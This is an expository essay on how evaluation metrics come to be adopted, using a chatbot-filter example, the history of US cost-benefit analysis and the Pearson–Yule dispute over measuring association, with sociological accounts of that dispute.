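# How researchers choose evaluation metrics, and what shapes the choice of AI safety metrics

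## What a metric is and how its adoption can be explained

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations into a number used to compare or judge things. A school's examination pass rate is a metric, and so is the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. Usually people can defend several metrics for the same question, and these can rank the same schools or chatbots differently, so somebody has to choose. Philosophers, sociologists, historians and economists explain such choices differently. Their disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies publish metrics as evidence that their systems are safe and lawmakers have started to rely on them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect such measurements to inform the European Union's AI Act, both in its requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity and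 in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

In AI, metrics usually come as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric for scoring performance on them. For example, a benchmark could be a thousand exam questions scored by the percentage of correct answers. Eriksson and colleagues add to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared framework for comparing models.

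Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property people say it measures. A hospital's death rate after surgery has low construct validity as a measure of surgical skill if the best surgeons take the sickest patients. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from consequential validity, which also covers what happens when people interpret a result and act on it. The death rate could also have low consequential validity if surgeons began to turn away risky patients to keep it low.

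### A worked example

Suppose a company screens 1,000 requests to a chatbot, 10 of which are harmful. Accuracy is the share of all requests that a filter sorts correctly. A filter that flags nothing sorts the 990 harmless requests correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A second filter catches 8 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. It sorts 8 + 950 = 958 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 95.8%, lower than that of the filter that flags nothing.

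Two other common metrics are recall, the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. A third, more selective filter catches 5 harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | undefined |
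| Broad | 8 of 10 | 40 | 95.8% | 80% | 16.7% |
| Selective | 5 of 10 | 5 | 99.0% | 50% | 50% |

The broad filter scores best on recall and the selective one on precision, while the selective filter and the one that flags nothing have the same accuracy. The rankings differ because each metric weighs the two kinds of mistake differently. If one missed harmful request is as bad as *c* false flags, the total damage is 10*c* for the filter that flags nothing, 2*c* + 40 for the broad one and 5*c* + 5 for the selective one. Flagging nothing is best when *c* is below 1, the selective filter is best between 1 and about 11.7, and the broad filter is best above that.

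The value of *c* depends on what a harmful answer can do and how much a refusal harms an innocent user, and the 1,000 requests don't supply it. Anyone who ranks the filters by accuracy has set *c* to 1, perhaps without noticing. This seems to be common. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from leading conferences in language processing and computer vision, and found that most of the frequently used metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error a model made. They say that machine learning researchers implicitly assume, among other things, that different failures are equivalent. The choice of *c* is a judgement, but it need not be arbitrary, since people can argue about it and bring evidence on harms. One can also ask why someone chose a particular value.

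### Good reasons, and the room they leave

The most natural explanation, the epistemic account, is that a community adopts a metric because the evidence and arguments for it are better. The classic source for this account is about scientific theories rather than metrics. In the 1960s the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that proof cannot settle the choice between rival theories, and critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. He answered in a 1970s essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, that scientists do share standards. A good theory agrees with observation (accuracy), contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories (consistency), extends beyond the facts it was built to explain (scope), brings order to scattered phenomena (simplicity) and leads to new findings (fruitfulness).

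These criteria are imprecise, and they can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the physics of the day, which needed a stationary earth. Whether it was simpler depended on how simplicity was defined. Predicting a planet's position took about as much computation in either system, but to explain the rough features of planetary motion, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn's example from chemistry shows that even a single criterion can support rival theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists could all value accuracy and still disagree about which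 of these successes mattered more. Kuhn called the criteria values because they guide a choice without determining it.

Metrics fit this picture well, arguably better than theories do. Researchers may agree that a metric should track the property in question, be easy to compute and allow comparison with older results, but weigh these criteria differently. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, points to a further difficulty. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories X, Y, Z, simplicity ranks them Y, Z, X, and scope ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three criteria then put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so majority rule produces a cycle. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking if it must also respect unanimity, compare any two options only by how the criteria rank those two,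 and let no single criterion decide everything. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, discuss the philosopher Samir Okasha's use of the theorem to argue that Kuhn's criteria cannot determine a choice at all, and reply by giving more weight to the subjective part that Kuhn left to the scientist. The filter example avoids the problem in another way, by using the number *c* to put both errors on one scale so that they can be added, though someone still has to choose *c*.

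In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects to Kuhn calling criteria "values" because the word suggests that people choose them freely, as two people may hold opposed values without either being wrong. For metrics, the objection is about half right. How many harmful requests a filter misses is a matter of fact, but how much each miss should count is partly a matter of value. If the epistemic account holds, arguments about the factual part should come before a metric spreads, and people of different backgrounds should come to agree once they have the evidence.

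### Interests and the symmetry principle

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that sociologists may explain a belief only where its rational merits do not already explain why people hold it. On this view, if a community adopted the better-supported metric, its reasons fully explain the choice, and social causes enter the explanation only if it adopted a worse one. Laudan's position was close to a consensus. In *Here and Everywhere*, a survey of the sociology of scientific knowledge, Shapin (1995) recalls that around 1970 almost everyone accepted a sociology of scientific error and almost nobody accepted a sociology of scientific knowledge proper.

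David Bloor rejected this division in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under his symmetry principle, accepted and rejected beliefs should be given the same kind of explanation. If social position helps to explain why the losing side liked its metric, a historian should look for the same sort of cause on the winning side. Shapin, a self-described participant in the field, argues that studying two beliefs by the same methods implies nothing about which is correct, although many readers took the principle to mean that all beliefs are equally true. He also denies that social causes necessarily contaminate knowledge. Scientists learn from a community what counts as evidence and whose reports to trust, so in his view all knowledge has a social side.

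According to the interest account of metrics, which grows out of this work, people adopt a metric because it serves the goals of a group or institution. Often those goals lead to the metric through a prior commitment, a belief or aim that people already held and that made the metric look natural to them. If the account is right, groups with different goals should prefer different metrics even when they have the same data and mathematical training.

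Laudan and Bloor disagree less about metrics than their quarrel suggests. When the choice depends on something like *c*, the evidence alone cannot settle it, so Laudan's own rule allows a sociological explanation. They disagree about cases where one metric really was better. Bloor's principle has a practical advantage in those cases, since it keeps historians from assuming that the metric deserved to be adopted just because it was. Its weakness is that every group has interests, and a patient historian can usually find one afterwards that matches the metric the group used. According to Shapin, the sociologist Stephen Cole complained in 1992 that the field had not produced a single case in which social processes demonstrably shaped the content of science. Shapin disagrees and points to a large body of case studies. One of these, Donald MacKenzie's study of the statisticians Karl Pearson and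 Udny Yule, directly concerns a metric.

### Distrust from outside

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) is the main source of the outside-pressure account, which holds that experts adopt fixed numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) calls the insistence on impersonal rules a cultural response to distrust, within a discipline and in the society around it. On this view, strict quantification is often a sign of weakness, because experts who lack the standing to rely on their judgement alone have to show a calculation that anyone can check.

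Porter's central case is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams, canals and flood defences. According to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, and the Corps had little need to standardise its methods. A flood control act of 1936 then required it to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised, but did not specify how to count either. In Porter's account, electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and waterways, sent representatives to congressional hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but their questions made the engineers' discretion hard to defend.

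Rival agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got the project, but the agencies counted these benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform rules looked like the only way to avoid another such dispute, and the agencies recruited economists to help develop them.

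Porter contrasts these American engineers with the French state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées. The French were estimating the value of roads and canals to their users in the nineteenth century, well before the Americans wrote such estimates into law. But they belonged to a technical elite that trained at the École Polytechnique and stood near the top of French society. According to The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, American engineers' judgement was less insulated from challenge than judgement in France or Britain. In this contrast, the French could use numbers at their own discretion, while the Americans had to follow a procedure that opponents could inspect.

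The contrast between France and the United States should not be drawn too sharply. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) notes that French engineers also came under political pressure when they helped decide which railways the state should fund. The two countries also differ in many ways besides trust, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The history of the American case is better evidence, because the same agency tightened its methods after opponents attacked them. Cases where experts continued to rely on their own judgment support the same explanation. Victorian actuaries told Parliament that no formula could establish whether an insurance company was sound, and they kept their discretion. Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of Porter's book, gives the example of high-energy physicists, who have ample mathematics but still rely heavily on personal knowledge of one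 another's reliability.

Porter grants that psychologists and sociologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics, since they study populations. He cites distrust only to explain why they insisted on one nearly mechanical way of using them.

### Credit, cost and convention

Economists and some philosophers model scientists as individuals who seek credit, which need not go to the most valid work. "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is one example. According to the incentive account, researchers adopt the metric that brings them the most reward for the effort it takes. They would pick a metric that is easy to compute and that reviewers accept, preferably one on which their own system looks good. If journals or regulators changed what they reward, researchers' metrics should change soon after, without any new argument about validity. Formal models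 derive how researchers would respond to particular rules, such as the significance levels used in drug approval.

Machine learning has broadly similar incentives. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Hutchinson and colleagues found few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task. They suspect, but did not test, that reviewers prefer novelty in the model, the task or the metric.

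Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. People who gain from a high score find ways to raise it without increasing the property it is meant to measure.

On the coordination account, a metric is worth using because others use it, so it can persist even when better ones exist. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analysed such situations in general. For example, which side of the road people drive on matters much less than that they all drive on the same side. If a researcher reports an unusual metric, even a valid one, neither they nor the reviewers can easily compare the result with earlier papers. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled papers from 2017 to 2021 and found two that still tested systems on a collection of English texts from 2003. Coordination would produce such habits, but comparability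 with past results is also a good scientific reason for them. Coordination is easier to distinguish from other explanations when researchers criticise a metric but keep using it, then all abandon it at about the same time. A formal model of adoption describes this more exactly for BLEU, a machine translation metric.

Calling the epistemic account "rational" and the others social is ambiguous, because "rational" has two senses here. It can mean having good reasons to believe that a metric measures what it should, or maximising a payoff, whatever the payoff is. A researcher who reports accuracy for the filters above because reviewers expect it, despite knowing that a filter can score well by doing nothing, is rational only in the second sense. Someone who ruins a promising career by insisting on a better metric may be rational only in the first. Porter complains that models of self-interest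 are flexible enough to fit almost any action. This complaint is fair whenever the modeller fills in the payoff afterwards, but it is much weaker if the modeller says in advance what people gain and what would make them stop.

### Telling the accounts apart

More than one account can be true of the same metric, because different accounts can explain different stages of its history. A metric may start with a good argument, spread because it is easy to use and persist because everyone already uses it. Several accounts apply to the Corps of Engineers. The idea that public works should be worth their cost is a sound reason, and people had defended projects in those terms since at least the seventeenth century. Ravetz observes that the methods of the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation matched their separate mandates, which is what the interest account would predict. The demand for a single procedure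 came out of the conflict. So it is more useful to ask how much each account explains, and at what stage, than to look for a single correct one.

The reasons people state for choosing a metric are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. Almost everyone who defends a metric in public says it is more valid or more useful, including people who chose it for some other reason. Stated reasons are stronger evidence when they date from before the choice, when they match private letters or internal records, or when the people giving them hold rival metrics to the same standard. Companies rarely publish internal records, so for many current metrics the published justification is the only evidence available.

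The timing of events is more informative. A validation study published after everyone has adopted a metric cannot explain why they adopted it, and a rule that experts set before anyone challenged them is poor evidence of outside pressure. The best evidence comes from observing who switches metrics when circumstances change, because the explanations then predict different behavior.

| Account | A change that should make people switch | An observation that would count against it |
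|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | New evidence that the metric misses the property | People accept the evidence and carry on as before |
| Interest | The group's or institution's goals shift | Groups with opposed goals settle on the same metric |
| Outside pressure | Outsiders gain or lose the power to contest expert judgement | Experts fix a strict rule while outsiders still defer to them |
| Incentive | Journals, funders or regulators reward something else | People keep a costly metric that earns them nothing |
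| Coordination | Enough other people switch | Users leave a common metric one by one, without waiting for others |

The causes of a metric's adoption are hard to separate because several circumstances usually change at once. The laws of the 1930s that set a cost-benefit standard for American water projects also funded far more of them, and the extra money brought stronger opponents. Porter emphasizes the opponents, and the hearings support him, but the dates alone would fit an explanation based on the programme's growth nearly as well.

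## Pearson and Yule on measuring association, 1900 to 1914

Two attributes are associated when people with one are more likely, or less likely, to have the other than people without it. Between 1900 and 1914, the British statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure the strength of an association with a single number. Pearson led the biometric school at University College London, which studied heredity and evolution statistically, and Yule had been his student and assistant. Because they had much the same mathematical training and often used the same tables, their dispute is a good test of the interest account's claim that different goals lead to different metrics.

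### Three smallpox epidemics

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, introduced the problem with records of smallpox patients from three places.

| Place | Vaccinated, recovered | Vaccinated, died | Unvaccinated, recovered | Unvaccinated, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1887–88 | 3,951 | 200 | 278 | 274 |
| Leicester, 1892–93 | 197 | 2 | 139 | 19 |
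| Homerton and Fulham hospitals, London, 1873–85 | 8,207 | 692 | 1,424 | 1,103 |

He asked where vaccination and recovery were most closely associated. The simplest index is the difference between the recovery rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. In Sheffield these were 95.2% and 50.4%, a difference of 0.45. A second index is the difference between the share of vaccinated people among those who recovered and their share among those who died. These were 93.4% and 42.2%, a difference of 0.51. A third index is the surplus of vaccinated survivors over the number expected if vaccination were unrelated to recovery. Of Sheffield's 4,703 patients, 3,951 were vaccinated and recovered, compared with an expected 3,733 or so. The surplus was 218 people, or 0.046 of all patients.

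| Index | Sheffield | Leicester | Homerton and Fulham | Order, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in recovery rates | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.36 | Sheffield, London, Leicester |
| Difference in share vaccinated | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | Sheffield, Leicester, London |
| Surplus of vaccinated survivors | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.062 | London, Sheffield, Leicester |

Each of the three indices ranks the places in a different order. They would agree if every epidemic had the same share of vaccinated patients and the same share of recoveries, but in practice these shares always vary, and each index responds to them differently. Leicester's epidemic was so mild that 88% of unvaccinated patients recovered, so the difference in recovery rates would have been only 0.12 even if every vaccinated patient had lived. Leicester also had a strong anti-vaccination movement, and 44% of its patients were unvaccinated,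 compared with 12% in Sheffield.

### Q and phi

A coefficient of association is meant to get around this difficulty. Let *a* be the number of vaccinated patients who recovered, *b* the vaccinated who died, *c* the unvaccinated who recovered and *d* the unvaccinated who died. Yule had proposed the coefficient *Q* in 1900:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

If the attributes are unrelated, *ad* equals *bc* and *Q* is 0. For Sheffield, *ad* is 3,951 × 274 = 1,082,574 and *bc* is 200 × 278 = 55,600, so *Q* is 1,026,974 / 1,138,174, or 0.90.

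The phi coefficient has the same numerator but a different denominator, the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For Sheffield this is 1,026,974 divided by about 2,143,000, or 0.48. Yule called phi the "product-sum correlation" because the ordinary correlation formula gives phi if one scores each patient 1 or 0 for vaccination and 1 or 0 for recovery. Phi is also the geometric mean of the first two indices in the table above (for Sheffield, the square root of 0.448 × 0.512).

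| Coefficient | Sheffield | Leicester | Homerton and Fulham |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| φ | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Leicester ranks second on *Q* and last by a wide margin on phi. The two coefficients also have different conditions for a perfect association. *Q* reaches 1 if no vaccinated patient dies, however many unvaccinated patients recover, while phi reaches 1 only if no vaccinated patient dies and every unvaccinated patient does.

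Yule thought that more than one coefficient could be legitimate. He accepted any formula that was 0 for unrelated attributes, stayed between −1 and 1, and rose with the surplus when the totals were fixed. The choice among such formulas depended on how easy they were to calculate, interpret and use in algebra. In the same paper he added another, the coefficient of colligation. It always ranks tables in the same order as *Q*, and it equals the value phi would take if one rescaled the table so that half the patients were vaccinated and half recovered. It is 0.63 for Sheffield, 0.57 for Leicester and 0.50 for the London hospitals.

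### The tetrachoric coefficient

Pearson's coefficient, which he also published in 1900, measures something different. He wanted to measure the inheritance of traits such as coat colour in horses, which breeders recorded as black, brown, bay and so on. He assumed that these categories reflected a continuous quantity, such as the amount of pigment in the hair, and tried to estimate the correlation he would have found if he could have measured that quantity. Statisticians now call the result the tetrachoric coefficient, though Yule called it the "normal coefficient". It works as follows for the Sheffield epidemic.

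1. Suppose that every patient has some degree of effective vaccination and some strength to resist smallpox. (Pearson put these labels on a similar table.) The hospital record shows only on which side of a cut-off the patient falls.
2. Assume that the two quantities jointly follow a normal distribution. Each then has a bell-shaped curve, and a single number, the correlation *r*, describes how they vary together.
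3. Place the cut-offs. In Sheffield 11.7% of patients were unvaccinated, which puts that cut-off 1.19 standard deviations below the mean. Since 10.1% died, the other cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean.
4. Find the value of *r* that reproduces the table. If *r* were 0, 1.2% of patients would be both unvaccinated and dead, and if *r* were 1, 10.1% would be. The actual share was 5.8%, which requires an *r* of about 0.77.

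The last step has no simple formula, so Pearson derived an infinite series for it. Yule called the mathematics magnificent but the series laborious to use, because a calculation could need four terms or more than twelve. Yule's paper doesn't give this coefficient for the three epidemics, but the same procedure yields about 0.61 for Leicester and 0.66 for the London hospitals. Leicester therefore comes last by the tetrachoric coefficient, as it does by phi but not by *Q*.

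### Yule's case

Yule's main argument for *Q* was that it does not change with the share of people vaccinated, as long as the death rates of the vaccinated and the unvaccinated stay the same. He imagined a hospital that gives a new remedy to a few randomly chosen patients, then to more, and finally to nearly all of them, while the death rates of the treated and the untreated stay constant. Yule thought any sensible person would be puzzled if the association between treatment and recovery started low, rose until about half the patients received the remedy, and then fell again. Phi and the tetrachoric coefficient both rise and fall in this way.

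If the recovery rates of Sheffield's vaccinated and unvaccinated patients had stayed the same, phi would have been 0.27 with 10% of the patients vaccinated, 0.50 with half vaccinated, and 0.20 with 99% vaccinated. *Q* is 0.90 in all three cases. The number of people vaccinated depended largely on how strictly local authorities enforced the law, so Yule did not want it to affect a measure of how well vaccination worked.

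He also denied that a continuous quantity lay behind these tables. A person has either had the operation or not, and in Yule's words those who died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Even if hidden quantities existed, nobody could check from a fourfold table whether they were normally distributed, because Pearson's model has three adjustable numbers (two cut-offs and a correlation) and the table contains exactly three independent proportions. The model can therefore be made to fit whether or not it is true.

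Yule tested the normal assumption on Pearson's own data, which is possible when a table has more than four cells. If the assumption holds, the coefficient should be about the same wherever one draws the line between "light" and "dark". Pearson had used records of eye colour in eight shades. For fathers and sons, he drew one line, between the third and fourth shades, and reported 0.55. Yule drew the lines in 16 different ways and got values from 0.27 to 0.58. The coefficient also varied for age, which is plainly continuous. The ages of over five million husbands and wives in the 1901 census had a true correlation of 0.91, but the tetrachoric coefficient ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 as Yule moved the dividing age.

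This mattered because Pearson had treated such values as ordinary correlations. He had put the resemblance between parents and children in eye colour at 0.44 to 0.55, about as strong as for stature. Yule estimated it at about one third, and got a similar figure for the coat colour of horses. He concluded that the published values for the inheritance of unmeasured traits were generally much too high. The weakness of his own estimate is that he numbered the colours and treated them as equally spaced, a method he admitted "sounds rash". But the variation between 0.27 and 0.58 doesn't depend on that method, and it is hard to reconcile with Pearson's assumption.

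Pearson himself had tested the assumption in his 1900 memoir, using the statures of fathers and sons. He found that the coefficient varied more than chance would explain, and warned that stature was about as favourable a case as anyone would find. According to Yule, Pearson seemed to have forgotten this warning within weeks, when he applied the method to coat colour in horses and eye colour in people without a similar test.

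### Pearson's case

Pearson accepted the normal assumption because it let him compare traits that were measured in different ways. For example, suppose two traits are inherited equally strongly, each with a correlation of 0.5 between brothers, but a researcher can measure one in inches and can only record the other as above or below average. If both traits are normally distributed, phi for the second trait is 0.33 and *Q* is 0.60. The researcher would conclude that heredity was weaker for the second trait if they used phi, and stronger if they used *Q*. The tetrachoric coefficient is 0.5, the same as the correlation for the first trait. It is the only one of the three that correctly shows whether two traits are equally heritable, as long as the normal assumption is roughly right.

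E. C. Snow, a statistician who spoke after Yule read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in April 1912, supplied figures that support Pearson here. The full measurements of fathers' and sons' heights gave a correlation of 0.52. Six ways of splitting the data gave tetrachoric coefficients between 0.52 and 0.59, values of *Q* between 0.64 and 0.71, and values of the new colligation coefficient between 0.36 and 0.42. Yule answered that neither *Q* nor the colligation coefficient was supposed to approximate the correlation. This was true, but it offered no better way to answer Pearson's question when only four cells were available, and Yule thought no trustworthy way could exist.

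The physician and statistician Major Greenwood also thought that Yule had dismissed the idea of hidden quantities too quickly. Doctors graded smallpox cases from a very sparse rash to a confluent one, and the grades formed something like part of a bell curve, so death might be the extreme end of a scale of severity. Vaccination could also be more or less effective. Yule conceded that this view of death could be defended, but he still considered the hypothesis unnecessary. He argued that whether a patient died depended on the strength of the attack as well as the patient's resistance, and that vaccinating fewer people in a town like Leicester did not change how well vaccination had worked in those who received it.

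Pearson's attack on *Q* did not rely on the normal distribution. *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates*, also from 1912, gives an invented example of 1,000 mothers, 750 of whom worked for pay both before and after the birth of a child, while 250 did so at neither time. *Q* is 1, which suggests a perfect relationship. But a finer record might divide the employed mothers into factory workers, charwomen and women who took work in at home, and show that many changed jobs after the birth. The relationship would then not be perfect, and a *Q* of 1 would have overstated what the data could show. Pearson preferred his coefficient of contingency, which is 0.71 for the coarse table and 0.755 for the finer one, because it stays below 1 when a coarse table could be hiding such changes.

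The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the tetrachoric coefficient, which Pearson acknowledged is also 1 for the coarse table. Greenwood raised a similar worry with an imagined group of 100 vaccinated people, none of whom died, and 50 unvaccinated people, two of whom died. *Q*, the colligation coefficient and the tetrachoric coefficient are all 1, although he calculated that the difference in death rates could easily be due to chance. Phi is only 0.16. Yule replied that a coefficient should measure only the size of an association, and that the evidence that the association is real is a separate question.

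By then the tone had become hostile. In 1911 David Heron, who worked in Pearson's eugenics laboratory, had attacked *Q* and listed phi among the methods that he said could never give correct results. Yule pointed out that phi was the ordinary correlation for a two-by-two table, and that Pearson had missed this in 1909 when he criticized the anthropologist Franz Boas for using it. Pearson and Heron answered Yule in 1913 with *On Theories of Association*, a paper of more than 150 pages that defended the tetrachoric coefficient and denied that phi had a reasoned theory behind it.

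On the technical questions, Yule was right about vaccination and largely right about eye colour, but Pearson had identified a real need that *Q* and phi could not meet. This does not explain why Pearson cared about that need so much more than Yule did.

### MacKenzie's explanation

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for the answer in the two men's goals. He made the argument in a 1978 article, *Statistical Theory and Social Interests*, and drew on it for a longer history, *Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (1981). Following the symmetry principle, he looked for the same kind of cause behind both men's positions and did not ask who had been right.

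His narrower claim is about what he called cognitive interests, meaning what researchers need their knowledge to do. Pearson was committed to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's hereditary qualities by influencing who has children. The traits that mattered most to eugenists, such as intelligence, temperament and insanity, were usually recorded in categories. To argue that they were inherited as strongly as stature, Pearson needed a coefficient for categories on the same scale as the correlation for measurements. Yule had no such aim. He worked on vaccination, poor relief and other subjects in which the categories themselves were of interest, so he could choose a coefficient to suit each problem.

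Pearson's publications fit this claim well. His Huxley Lecture of 1903 relied on tetrachoric coefficients to compare the inheritance of mental and moral traits with that of physical ones. In a 1910 lecture on nature and nurture, he compared correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings, for traits such as stature and eye colour, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 between children's characteristics and conditions such as their father's wages. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. He used several kinds of coefficient in the lecture, so the comparison made sense only if they shared a scale.

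The 1912 memoir also shows how strongly Pearson was drawn to the correlation scale. He began with the probability that an association had arisen by chance, which requires no hidden normal variables, and then looked for a way to convert it into a correlation. He explained that people cannot grasp improbabilities with thirty zeros but have a feel for a correlation of 0.6. That reason is plausible, and it would apply to a botanist as much as to a eugenist. Still, Pearson had something like a prior commitment to the scale, which looked natural to him because he already thought about heredity in terms of correlation.

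MacKenzie's claim doesn't require that Pearson distorted his results. In the Huxley Lecture, Pearson calculated the resemblance between brothers' eye colours as the average of four splits and got 0.54. By Yule's estimate, the single split Pearson had used in earlier work would have given about 0.64. The average was lower, but it was very close to the 0.52 he had found in older data. His choice of the average suggests that he cared more about agreement between traits and between studies than about making heredity look strong, though he did not give this as his reason.

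More broadly, MacKenzie argued that eugenics served the interests of the professional middle class, whose position rested more on education and expertise than on land or capital. Eugenics ranked people by inherited ability, which flattered this group and offered its members a role as advisers to the state. If he is right, class indirectly influenced statistical theory, because class interests shaped eugenics, and eugenics shaped the needs that Pearson designed his coefficient to meet.

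The two claims need different evidence. For the narrower one, a historian can compare what Pearson was trying to find out with what he could learn from each coefficient. For the wider one, a historian would have to show that people of that class tended to support eugenics because of their position, and that Pearson did so for that reason. Yule is a difficult case for the wider claim because he too was an educated man who earned his living by his expertise, yet eugenics did not guide his research.

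### Objections to the explanation

Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, disputes MacKenzie's view that the biometric school applied the tetrachoric coefficient mainly to eugenics and needed it for that purpose. Magnello used Pearson's letters and laboratory records to show that he kept his biometric and eugenic work apart. His Biometric Laboratory did long statistical studies, while the Eugenics Laboratory mainly collected family trees, more than 500 in about two years. The Eugenics Laboratory belonged to Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, and Pearson took charge of it in 1907 with great hesitation, as a favour to the elderly Galton. He told Galton that biometric methods were not what eugenics needed, and offered to hand over the directorship after a year.

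The dates support part of the objection. Pearson published the coefficient seven years before he ran the Eugenics Laboratory, and his first uses of it included work on the coats of horses. "Heredity" describes his immediate need better than "eugenics" does. But the separation was less complete than Magnello's title implies. Workers in the Eugenics Laboratory borrowed rooms and instruments from the Biometric Laboratory, and biometricians helped train them. The Eugenics Laboratory's workers drew up family trees, then measured relationships with several coefficients, including the tetrachoric. The 1910 lecture on nature and nurture, which Magnello criticises for putting too much weight on statistical results, is an example of the comparison that MacKenzie says eugenics required. A commitment to eugenics could also have guided Pearson's work long before he ran a laboratory devoted to it.

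Magnello adds that Pearson chose each coefficient to suit the type of data, and that the Eugenics Laboratory used phi for true either-or attributes such as vaccination. But in his 1900 memoir, Pearson applied the tetrachoric coefficient to vaccination and recovery from smallpox, and Magnello elsewhere lists smallpox among its uses. Pearson's rules for matching coefficients to data may have become stricter over time, but they cannot explain why he preferred the tetrachoric coefficient at the start.

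Others doubt that the class argument explains anything further. In *Hereditary Genius*, a 1981 review of MacKenzie's book, the geneticist Edwards praised its history and said that the chapter on contingency tables broke new ground. But he thought the social theory was unnecessary because it was obvious wherever it succeeded. He accepted that a scientist's background naturally influences what he works on, but thought that how a class tends to behave reveals as little about one scientist's thinking as the behaviour of a gas reveals about the path of one molecule. He also pointed to R. A. Fisher, another committed eugenist, whose main statistical innovations MacKenzie admitted he could not generally explain by eugenics.

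This criticism of the class claim is persuasive. MacKenzie conceded that in Pearson's case he had found only a "match" between beliefs and social interests. He defended the approach as describing tendencies that most individuals need not show most of the time. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test on two people. The narrower claim is easier to defend. It isn't obvious that eugenics would affect the choice between two formulas, as opposed to the choice of a subject. Fisher's case doesn't refute the narrower claim either, because the claim is that a particular problem called for a particular tool, and Fisher worked on other problems.

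In *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981), the sociologist Steve Woolgar raised a more general doubt about whether historians can know what anyone's interests were, using MacKenzie's study as an example. He argued that sociologists of science show how scientists construct facts from ambiguous evidence, but then treat interests as if they were simply there to be found. In his view, analysts infer interests from letters and papers, and choose the reading that fits the behaviour those interests are supposed to explain. Woolgar wanted sociologists to stop using interests as causes and to study how people attribute interests to one another.

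Explaining Pearson's preference for the tetrachoric coefficient by his interest would be circular if that preference were the only evidence of the interest. But other evidence, including his lectures on eugenics and the titles of his memoirs on inheritance, would have existed whichever coefficient he had used. A historian can misinterpret such documents, but other historians can check the interpretation. If the possibility of error ruled out interests as causes, it would also rule out reasons, because historians also have to infer from documents which arguments convinced Yule.

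Much of the disagreement comes from leaving unclear what the interest is meant to explain. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, finds this vagueness in many case studies. He proposes that a causal explanation should say why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative, and identify what made the difference. For a deliberate action, that is usually the beliefs and aims the person reasoned from. On this account, an interest explains a choice if the person would have chosen otherwise without it. He believes the objections to interest explanations confused insiders such as Woolgar as well as philosophers, and thinks most of them lose their force once the alternative is explicit.

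Applied to this dispute, his method separates several questions:

- **Why did Pearson want an estimate of a hidden correlation rather than any convenient index?** His interest in comparing measured and unmeasured traits answers this well. In 1900 he praised *Q* as elegant and simple, but considered agreement with the normal correlation worth the extra labour.
- **Why did he use the tetrachoric coefficient rather than phi for inherited traits?** Part of the answer is technical. Phi would have made equally heritable traits look unequal. Pearson also failed for years to see that phi was an ordinary correlation, which was a mistake and needs no interest to explain it.
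- **Why did he continue to report the values as correlations after his own test had cast doubt on the assumption?** Here the interest account is more useful than the epistemic one, since he had the contrary evidence and had published it. Habit, the labour of repeated tests and loyalty to his own invention are possible causes too, and the documents don't separate them.
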